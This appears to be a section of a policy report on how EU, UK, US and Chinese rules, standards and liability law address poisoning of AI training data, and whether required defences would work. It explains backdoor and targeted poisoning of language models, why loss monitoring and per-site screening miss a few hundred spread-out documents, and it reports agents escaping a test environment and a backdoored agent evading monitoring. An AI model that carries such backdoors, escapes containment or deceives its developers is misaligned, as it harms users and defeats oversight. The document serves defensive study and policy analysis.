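Article 15 requires measures against poisoning "where appropriate", and the Act relies on harmonised standards to make such phrases specific. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards for high-risk systems. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on separate projects for cybersecurity (draft standard prEN 18282) and for the quality and governance of datasets (draft standard prEN 18284).

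In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties, citing delays in the standards and in the appointment of national authorities. Without a finished cybersecurity standard, providers and inspectors have no agreed way to tell whether a defence against poisoning is good enough. The draft standards support the rules on high-risk systems, so finishing them would not settle what Article 55 requires of a general chatbot's provider.

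A provider of a high-risk system may also be able to rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. A system that meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covered only passwords and software updates would be little evidence of whether anyone had poisoned the training data.

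### From the UK code to a European standard

The most specific European provisions on poisoned web data began in Britain. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, after a consultation in which 80 percent of respondents supported the plan. The code is voluntary, and the government intended from the start to turn it into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards organisation that works mainly on telecommunications.

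ETSI published its version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. After a formal approval procedure that autumn, it adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), still refers to "the voluntary Code". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

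Both texts have the same provisions on public training data. They warn that such data "might have been poisoned" and that discovery "is likely to occur after training (if at all)". Developers therefore "shall document" how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. This record "should include at a minimum" the source, "such as the URL of the scraped page", and the date and time of collection.

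The purpose is to let developers check whether a reported attack is in their data. Page addresses would help in the same way as the source labels in China's draft GB/T 45652, with the same limits. Collection times would also help. If somebody bought an expired domain in May, a developer could remove the pages its crawler collected from that domain afterwards and keep the earlier ones. The time of a Wikipedia snapshot would show whether the snapshot could contain a particular malicious edit.

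The record may also be less detailed than it sounds. Both documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so developers must document their sources but are only advised to record each page's address. A developer that noted only which Common Crawl releases it had used could arguably conform. The Chinese draft is stricter because it requires a label on every sample.

Other provisions of EN 304 223 deal with poisoning less directly:

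- Developers, and others who control the data, "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs", as far as their access allows. ETSI defines sanitisation as including the removal of errors and malicious content, but gives no method or pass mark.
- Developers and the organisations that deploy their systems must analyse security threats. They are advised to include data poisoning in this analysis.
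- If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the organisations that deploy the system, which must then tell users.
- Deploying organisations are advised to analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by data poisoning.

The duty to pass on unresolved threats might require a warning on every chatbot trained on a corpus taken from the web, because probably no developer can rule out poison in one. A general warning would not help a patient decide whether to believe a particular answer about warfarin. It would be more useful to a hospital, which could check the chatbot's drug advice against an established database.

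EN 304 223 is separate from the CEN-CENELEC standards, and following it does not create a presumption that a provider complies with the AI Act. It refers to the Act mainly to explain how ETSI's terms for developers and operators correspond to the Act's providers and deployers. A customer can still write the standard into a contract, and ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a supplier meets it. Customers could also write into their contracts the guidance on AI data security that American agencies and their foreign partners issued in May 2025.

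## What do the United States and its security partners ask for?

The United States appears to have no general federal rule requiring developers to protect training data against poisoning. Federal agencies instead publish guidance, parts of which customers can write into contracts. The Trump administration has shown little interest in binding rules. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president expressed a preference in September for working with AI companies over regulating them. Rules on particular products, such as medical devices, may still cover poisoned data indirectly.

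### The joint guidance of May 2025

The most detailed official advice on poisoned data is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Some of the advice is for companies that build foundation models, the large models on which others build products.

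The agencies sort the risks into three groups.

| Group | What can go wrong | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data supply chain | Outside data or models contain errors or poison, or someone alters data after collection | Provenance records, hashes, digital signatures, certification by suppliers |
| Maliciously modified data | Someone plants harmful or false examples | Anomaly detection, data cleaning, fact-checking, more clean data |
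| Data drift | The inputs a system receives stop resembling its training data | Monitoring, regular retraining |

The second group is broader than its name. It also includes missing metadata, statistical bias and accidental duplicates, none of which requires an attacker.

Data drift can also occur without an attacker. In one of the agencies' examples, an upstream source switches from miles to kilometres and the model misreads the new numbers. The agencies suggest that gradual changes are probably drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. That test is reasonable for a system that keeps learning from new data or searches the live web. It won't reveal poison from pretraining, because the fault is present from the model's first day in service and there is no change to notice.

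In their advice on modified data, the agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this does little against a backdoor and can strengthen it, though it may still help against general damage to a model's writing.

The agencies also suggest asking several different models and taking the majority answer. Suppose each of three models has a probability *p* of having learned the false claim about warfarin, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability

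3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 0.1 this comes to 0.028, so voting cuts the risk by more than two-thirds. But models from different companies often learn from the same web pages. If all three had learned the claim from the planted page, they would give the same wrong answer, and the vote would not correct it.

### How a hash or signature reveals a change

For data that a developer has already collected, the guidance relies heavily on cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, while even a tiny change gives a completely different one. If *H* is the hash function and *d* is the original dataset, the publisher computes

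*h* = *H*(*d*)

and makes *h* public. A developer who downloads a copy, *d*′, computes *H*(*d*′) and accepts the copy only if the result equals *h*.

Suppose the dataset contains a leaflet that warns patients not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, and someone deletes the word "not" from the stored copy. The new hash won't match the original. With SHA-256, a widely used function that produces 256-bit codes, an altered file would match by chance about once in 10<sup>77</sup> attempts.

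A hash on its own has an obvious weakness. If the publisher keeps the dataset and its hash on the same server, an intruder who changes one can replace the other. A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. Signing combines the hash with the private key:

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*d*))

Anyone can then use the public key to check whether *s* matches the copy they received. An intruder can still change the data and compute a new hash, but can't produce a matching signature without the private key. The developer also has to know whose public key it is. NSA and its partners recommend trusted certificate authorities, which vouch for the owners of keys. They also recommend signature standards that a future quantum computer should not be able to break.

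The agencies want people to sign revisions as well as originals, so that each change carries the signature of whoever made it. They also recommend an append-only record, to which people can add entries but in which they can't quietly alter old ones. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new hash:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(entry<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

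Changing the tenth entry changes its hash, and therefore every later hash. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit all the data. This is a good defence against an intruder and would make sabotage by an employee easier to trace, but it wouldn't stop an employee with permission to edit the data from signing a harmful change.

### Why the original may still be dishonest

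These checks don't expose a false claim that was already on the page when the publisher computed the hash. Every later copy matches the hash, and the signature is valid. The developer learns only that nobody has changed the page since the publisher signed it, which doesn't protect the patient from the false claim.

Wikipedia snapshots have the same problem, because a signature would protect a malicious edit along with everything else. The agencies recommend much the same remedies as Carlini and colleagues, but admit that these depend on trusted people noticing the bad edit, and that subtle changes are harder to stop when they look valid to a human reader. They give a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. Credentials help show whether a file is authentic, but not whether its content is true.

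Pages taken from the web are even harder to verify, because no trusted earlier version exists to compare them with. A change between two visits is weak evidence of poisoning, since honest owners also rewrite their pages. The agencies suggest a consensus approach, such as accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need to poison many sites instead of one.

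Consensus is difficult to apply to a language model's training corpus. Most of the useful prose appears in only one place, so requiring several sources for every passage would discard nearly everything. Software could compare claims instead of wording, but a network like Pravda can publish the same false claim on more than 190 sites, while a true statement about a rare drug interaction may appear on only a few. The developer would have to judge which sites are independent of one another, and the agencies themselves call picking trusted domains ad hoc and insufficient.

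The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it properly, until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Few small developers could follow that advice and still pretrain a general language model, because so much of the training text comes from the web.

### What a supplier's certificate is worth

Most organisations that use AI buy a finished model and never see its training data. The agencies advise them to consider requiring the supplier to formally certify that its systems are "free from known compromised data".

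The word "known" makes the certificate easy to give. A developer that knew of no poison could sign it, whether or not it had looked for any. The certificate would exclude a supplier that had found poison and used the data anyway, and it might help a customer in a later dispute. The agencies ask more of dataset publishers, who should certify, as far as they are able, that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. Nobody could honestly certify that of billions of web pages without relying heavily on that qualification.

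They also suggest, more usefully, that a supplier should ideally describe its filtering methods and provide evidence that the methods work, such as test results. A hospital buying a prescription checker could ask how much poisoned data the supplier had planted in a trial corpus and how much of it the filters had caught. Most hospitals couldn't run such a test themselves, but they could compare two suppliers' answers.

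The agencies write that builders of foundation models must make every effort to remove malicious and inaccurate data, but that filtering at web scale is still being researched, which makes it "impractical to prescribe precise methods". The American guidance is vaguer than China's GB/T 45654, which sets pass marks, but more open about the difficulty of filtering. The Chinese pass marks are for prohibited content, which is easier to recognise than poison.

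### NIST's names for the attacks

The guidance draws on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They divide AI into predictive systems, which classify things or make forecasts, and generative systems such as chatbots. Within each, they group attacks mainly by what the attacker damages. An attack on availability makes the system unusable or much less useful. One on integrity makes it produce the wrong output, and one on privacy exposes information. For generative AI, their index contains four types of poisoning:

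| Type | NIST identifier | Listed under | A case from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability, integrity | Poison Fountain's attempt to damage models in general |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Integrity | A planted claim about one drug combination |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity, privacy | A trigger that makes a model repeat its confidential prompt |
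| Model poisoning | NISTAML.051 | Supply chain | A doctored model uploaded for others to build on |

The last column applies NIST's types to cases NIST doesn't discuss. The identifiers are useful because a customer can ask a supplier how it tests for NISTAML.023 and both will know the question is about backdoors. "Poisoning" alone could mean anything from malware in a model file to paid articles that a chatbot finds online.

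Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Their taxonomy therefore excludes the scanning error behind "vegetative electron microscopy", although the joint guidance covers accidental errors too. They also set no threshold for acceptable risk, which they consider too dependent on the use. The document is voluntary and creates no legal defence, so a developer that followed it would get no equivalent of the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard in the EU.

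NIST published a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, the systems that act on a user's behalf, and indexes attacks on them separately, according to NIST's bulletin (2026). This change seems sensible because Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents ran an attacker's program on the user's machine, which is a more direct harm than a wrong answer.

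### Two unfinished NIST projects

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", and federal agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI". The order didn't rename documents already published, so readers looking for NIST's newer work will find both terms on its website for the same technology.

One of the projects is a profile that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, is meant to help organisations secure their own AI systems, defend against attacks that use AI, and use AI in their defence. Poisoning mostly falls under the first of these aims. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft for public comment during 2026 and held three working sessions on it in April and May. In the autumn,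 NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The finished profile will be voluntary, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*.

The other project could affect federal agencies more, because they already have to apply security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 to their own systems. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of these controls, such as restricting who can change a file, and an overlay is a selection of them adapted for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays: using and adapting a language model, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents, and security for AI developers.

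The overlay for developers is the most relevant to pretraining, but NIST began with predictive AI. It had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In October 2026, the newest document on the project's page was still an annotated outline for discussion, released that January (NIST, 2026). Organisations outside government will be free to adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, in NIST's words. A contract could require particular controls, but NIST has no finished text on language models that a customer could cite yet.

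### How companies use the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS

Many security teams start from shorter, more practical lists. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main risks to products built on language models. CyberSaint, which sells risk-management software, says in *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* that teams use the list to plan tests, choose controls and report risks to auditors and boards. CyberSaint gives no figures for how many companies do this or how thoroughly.

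The 2025 edition of OWASP's list ranked data and model poisoning fourth. To prevent poisoning, OWASP recommended version control for data, checks on suppliers, tests in which people play the attacker, and a bill of materials, which lists a model's components and datasets. These measures are useful. With a bill of materials, for example, a company could check whether it had used a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned.

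Monitoring training loss, another of its recommendations, is less promising against a small attack. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text, averaged over tokens. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0000016 of the data. Even if every poisoned token had a loss 10 points higher than an ordinary one, the average would rise by only

10 × 0.0000016 = 0.000016

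which nobody would notice on a chart where the loss is typically around 2. A developer who examined the loss of each document separately might catch gibberish this way, but probably not a fluent article containing a false claim.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026, based partly on thousands of recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that data and model poisoning fell to fifth place and that the category now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. Excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system too much power to act, rose from sixth to third, which by itself pushed supply-chain risks to fourth and poisoning from fourth to fifth. The lower rank therefore doesn't mean that poisoning has become less dangerous.

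Recorded incidents are also a poor guide to hidden attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, so the ranking evidently reflects practitioners' judgement as well. That judgement is useful for assessing poisoning, because an unused backdoor leaves no incident to record.

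MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the federal government, runs a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. The catalogue describes the techniques an attacker might use at each stage and includes case studies. OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning cites the ATLAS case study on Microsoft's Tay chatbot. A company can use OWASP's list to decide which risks to worry about, and its testers can use ATLAS to work out what an attacker would do.

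An appendix to the 2026 OWASP edition matches each of its ten risks to ATLAS and several NIST documents. Cyber Security News describes this as a way for teams to add language-model risks to their existing threat models. A company could take poisoning from the OWASP list, use ATLAS to plan a test and record the result under the NIST heading that its auditor expects. This would show that the company had considered poisoning, but its value as a defence would depend on the test.

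### Congress, procurement and California

Members of Congress had proposed several bills on frontier AI by December 2026, but none had become law. The main proposals would have a federal regulator evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. If the evaluators tested only finished models, they could miss a backdoor for the same reason other testers do. They would have a somewhat better chance of finding one if the law also let them examine training data and provenance records.

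Procurement could produce binding duties sooner. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. Such a framework binds suppliers only once it is written into their contracts, and it doesn't bind companies that never sell to the military. It could still benefit ordinary users if a supplier sold the same model to the Pentagon and the public, because both would get a model trained on the cleaned corpus.

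California's 2024 training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, when the data was collected, and whether and why the developer cleaned or otherwise modified it.

The question about cleaning is the closest the law comes to data integrity. The list of required items contains nothing on poisoning, hashes or checks for tampering, and the law sets no minimum for cleaning. A developer that had filtered nothing could comply by stating that it had filtered nothing. Like the EU's public summary, California's would not let an outsider trace a single planted page. (State laws on reporting AI incidents are a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

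## Who is responsible when a deployed model turns out to be poisoned?

A company that sells or uses a poisoned model may have to pay for the harm even though someone else planted the text in the training data, depending heavily on the kind of harm. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a patient who bleeds after a tool wrongly lists ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin can claim compensation. The rules don't cover a bank customer who follows bad advice and loses only money.

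Suppose that in January 2027 a bank in the EU launches an assistant under its own name, using another company's model. The model's provider pretrained it partly on web pages from a data supplier, including pages on which a fraudster falsely claimed that an investment scheme had a state deposit guarantee. A customer asks the assistant whether the scheme is safe, the assistant repeats the claim, and the customer loses €20,000.

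The wording of the main statutes is settled, but how they apply to poisoned pretraining data is mostly a matter of interpretation, because there seem to be no court decisions on it yet.

### Who has to report the bad advice?

The AI Act may not make anyone responsible. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The bank is the assistant's provider because it offers the assistant under its own name, but an assistant that only answers questions is probably not high-risk. It would be high-risk if it assessed customers for loans.

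Even for a credit system, it is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 begins. Article 73 is in Chapter IX of the Act, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026 as the general date of application. However, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement to December 2027 covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the definition of high-risk systems. A bank could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until that definition applies.

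A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lost savings don't clearly fit any of these categories. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats damage to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and says the damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. This test suits physical property better than money, although the effect on people's livelihoods is also a factor.

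For many banks, only the fundamental-rights category would apply. Article 73 exempts providers from reporting the other categories if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, and the draft applies this exemption to financial companies covered by the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Those companies report major technology incidents to their own regulators, but a false answer may not count as such an incident if all the bank's systems are working normally. The European Commission also reads the fundamental-rights category narrowly, as covering significant interference on a large scale. That would probably include a credit system that had learned from poisoned data to reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

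A bank that only used another company's high-risk system would be a deployer. It would have to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, and the provider's duties pass to the bank if the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours.

The model's provider has a separate duty under Article 55 only if the model poses systemic risk. The Code of Practice, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets its signatories deadlines that mostly match those in the European Commission's *Article 73* text.

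| Result | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and neither first report has to identify poisoning as the cause. Under the Code, the analysis of causes can follow in updates, due at least every four weeks, and in a final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission maintains that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will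 hold in practice.

One part of Article 73 could be especially useful in a poisoning case, where the corpus may be the only evidence of an attack. A provider investigating a reported incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission gives overwriting training datasets as an example of what to consider. But this rule applies only after a report, and in the bank's case there may never be one.

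As a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model, the bank can also complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. Those articles don't clearly require anyone to keep poison out of pretraining data, so the bank would probably have to base its complaint on missing documentation or, for a model with systemic risk, weak cybersecurity.

### What if someone finds the poison before it does harm?

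If an engineer at the model's provider discovers the planted pages before any customer has lost money, the AI Act would not normally require a report, because a serious incident must already have led to harm. The OECD calls a potentially harmful event a "hazard" rather than an incident. The Code uses the term "near miss" for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, and signatories report near misses only as supporting data when they report an actual incident.

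The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches covers breaches to which the signatory's model has contributed. That could well include a poisoned agent running an attacker's program on the bank's computers, but probably not an unused backdoor. One could argue that poisoning a model is itself a cyberattack, but the Code's wording concerns the results of the model's involvement, not what someone did to the model.

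California's SB 53 might reach a few cases before they cause harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Developers report critical safety incidents through the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. As enacted, the law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

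- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or from their modification or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning broadly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

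The false claim about the investment scheme is none of these, even after customers lose money. A backdoor in a powerful agent might count as the fourth kind even before it hurts anyone, if the agent evades the developer's monitoring. A developer could object that the deception is the attacker's, not the model's. If the law applies, the developer normally has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

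In most cases, then, a developer that found poison early could retrain the model without notifying either government. Other developers that had trained on the same dataset might never learn it was poisoned.

State officials can also use more general laws. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records after its agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They cited possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. The incident did not involve poisoning, and a subpoena doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, but the case shows that officials can demand evidence without relying on an AI incident statute.

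### How do the EU's product liability rules work?

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. If the bank had launched its assistant in 2025, a later switch to a newly trained model might still bring it under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

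An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. The bank would therefore be liable for the assistant, and the model's provider would be liable for the model as a defective component. An injured customer could claim the full amount from either. If a nonprofit had released the model for free, outside any commercial activity, only the bank would be liable.

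But the directive probably doesn't cover the damage the bank's customer suffered. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use professionally, but not for purely financial loss. If the assistant had also deleted the customer's family photographs, the customer could claim for those unless they could be recovered for free.

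The patient harmed by a prescription checker has a much better case, though it is unsettled whether the checker's output counts as "information". The directive's explanatory introduction excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A company could argue that a wrong sentence about warfarin is information, like a misprint in a medical book. The patient could reply that the software generated the sentence, and that hospitals buy the tool to prevent harmful drug combinations. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This requirement helps the patient here but would help less against a general chatbot.

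A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also take into account cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, so a known weakness in how a company protected its training data could count against it. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not how the defect arose. This helps because tracing one wrong answer to one web page may be impossible. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Failing to follow a voluntary standard such as EN 304 223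 would not trigger this presumption.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Blaming the poisoner would not reduce the company's liability to the patient. The company's most promising defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This defence looks weak for a false claim that the model repeats to everyone, because a tester could have asked about the two drugs. It is stronger for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, although a court might hold that the general danger was already well known. Member states can remove this defence for certain products, so liability may differ between countries.

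The data supplier's position is less clear. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items, which might cover a dataset. But a collection of web pages looks like information, and it is debatable whether training integrates those pages into the model. The supplier probably faces more risk from its contract with the model's provider than from the directive.

### Would English law help the customer?

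The revised directive doesn't apply in England. If the bank and customer are both there, the customer may have a better chance of recovering a financial loss than under the directive, but would generally have to prove that someone was careless.

English courts usually don't award negligence damages for purely financial loss to people with no close connection to the defendant. *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1963 House of Lords decision, established an exception for cases where the defendant takes responsibility for a statement and the claimant reasonably relies on it. The defendant in that case, a bank, avoided liability because it had given a reference about a client's finances "without responsibility". The customer could use this exception against the bank that offered the assistant, but would struggle to use it against the model's provider or the data supplier, who had no dealings with the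 customer.

The customer would still have to show that the bank had failed to take reasonable care. Failure to test the assistant on questions about deposit guarantees would be fairly persuasive evidence of this, unlike failure to inspect a pretraining corpus that the bank never held. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* warns that poor control of data could create a "potential negligence risk", especially when companies fine-tune models on their own data. This is a law firm's opinion and cites no judgment in support.

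The customer might also have a claim in contract. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and a business can't exclude that duty in its terms. The customer would have to prove that the assistant was part of a service under the contract and, again, that the business failed to take reasonable care.

Businesses can agree on stricter terms with each other. Penningtons Manches Cooper recommend warranties of data integrity, rights to audit the supplier, deadlines for reporting incidents, and clauses on who pays for harm. If the provider warranted that its training data contained no malicious content, the bank could claim for a breach without proving that the provider was careless. A warranty covering only "known" compromised data, like the certificate that NSA and its partners suggest, would help the bank much less.

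A cap on liability can matter as much as the warranty. Suppose 300 customers lose £20,000 each and the bank repays the full £6 million. If its contract limits the provider's liability to £1 million, the bank bears the other £5 million, unless a court finds the cap unreasonable or the bank has insurance. The provider could claim against its data supplier if their contract allows it. If the provider took the pages from a free archive, it would probably have nobody to claim against except the poisoner.

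### What does the poisoner risk?

The fraudster in the bank's case has the weakest legal position of anyone involved. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest false statement made for gain can be fraud even if only a machine receives it. Victims could also sue for deceit. In practice, it is hard to find the fraudster and prove that the planted pages caused the loss.

Computer-misuse law is harder to apply to poisoning if nobody broke into a computer system. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an act in relation to a computer that one knows is unauthorised, intending to impair a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about these effects can also be enough. Secretly altering a developer's stored corpus would clearly risk prosecution, but someone who publishes a page and waits for a crawler could argue that the developer chose to collect it.

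A prosecutor might reply by citing *DPP v Lennon* (2006), which concerned a teenager who sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a computer owner's implied consent to receive email didn't extend to messages sent to disrupt the system. The same reasoning could apply to text written to corrupt a model, but a web publisher doesn't send that text to anyone, whereas Lennon sent his emails to a chosen target.

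The rules for paid manipulators are more settled. EU consumer law bans businesses from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote products, and the UK has had a similar ban since April 2025. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibits false or misleading commercial promotion. Both the seller of a campaign like the one for the Apollo-9 wristband and the client who ordered it could break such rules, whether the fake reviews reached a chatbot through training or live search. Competitors may also have claims over misleading comparisons. GEO is generally lawful if it publishes only honest information about a product and discloses advertising where the law requires it.

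A protester, such as an organiser of Poison Fountain, is usually not promoting a product, so advertising and consumer law probably don't apply. However, the project's declared aim of damaging AI systems would help a prosecutor prove intent. Defence lawyers could argue that the developer sent the crawler, especially if it ignored a site's request not to be crawled. A developer suing for compensation would need to prove actual damage, and there is no public evidence of any.

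An artist who alters their own work has a stronger defence. Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool, makes small changes to an image that can teach an image model the wrong association but leave the picture recognisable to people. The artist owns the picture and is not using it to mislead buyers. EU copyright law also lets artists opt out of commercial data mining, so a developer that ignored an opt-out might be complaining about the result of its own unlawful copying.

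Even so, owning a picture doesn't automatically give an artist permission to damage someone else's system. A court might distinguish Nightshade from Glaze, a tool by the same team that mainly stops models from imitating an artist's style. Glaze users can more easily claim to be protecting their own work, while someone who spreads Nightshade images widely to damage models is legally closer to the protester.

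## Would the required measures stop a poisoning attack?

The measures that governments and standards bodies require or advise would probably not stop an attacker who placed a few hundred well-written documents across many websites. They would stop cruder attacks, and some would help a developer trace an attack once someone discovered it. The most promising defences against hidden triggers examine the finished model, but researchers have tested them mainly on fairly small models with simple backdoors.

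Suppose a developer has collected 260 million documents, and an attacker wrote 250 of them. In tests by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in every model. At 1,000 tokens per document, the developer's corpus would be about as large as the one used for the largest model in those tests, and the poisoned documents would make up about 0.0001 percent of it.

### Screening sources

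A developer screens a source by checking a sample of its pages and rejecting the whole source if too many are bad. China's GB/T 45654 sets the limit at 5 percent. If all 250 poisoned documents were on one site of 10,000 pages, their share would be

250 / 10,000 = 2.5 percent

and the site should pass, even if the person checking it recognised every poisoned page. With a sample of 100 pages, the check would reject the site only about 4 percent of the time, by chance.

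This example makes the check look more effective than it is, because the limit counts only "illegal and unhealthy" information. A document that pairs a trigger with gibberish contains none, so the checker would probably record a share of zero. The attacker could also put one page on each of 250 sites, which no sensible limit per site would catch.

Screening keeps out sites that mostly publish prohibited material, and a developer who learned of a propaganda network could exclude its domains. NSA and its partners go further and advise using only authoritative sources where possible. Following that advice would leave an attacker fewer places to publish. But most developers would consider Wikipedia a good source, and its snapshots can still contain malicious edits.

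### Filtering a known topic

A filter checks each document separately, usually with keywords or a classifier. The best evidence that filtering can change what a model learns comes from *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and treated any document with two or more of those terms as suspect.

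The strict version of the filter removed every suspect document, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining data. In a milder version, a classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents reviewed the suspects in the last stage of training and cleared about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

The researchers then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. On the harder of two tests about the removed subject, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on other subjects showed no clear loss. The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. However, they could still use the dangerous information when the prompt contained it. Filtering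 a corpus therefore wouldn't protect a chatbot from retrieval poisoning.

This is strong evidence for filtering a subject the developer can name in advance. An unknown trigger is much harder to filter, partly because the developer has no examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list and classifier from thousands of documents on the subject. A developer facing a new backdoor doesn't know which words the poisoned documents share, and the rest of each document could be about anything.

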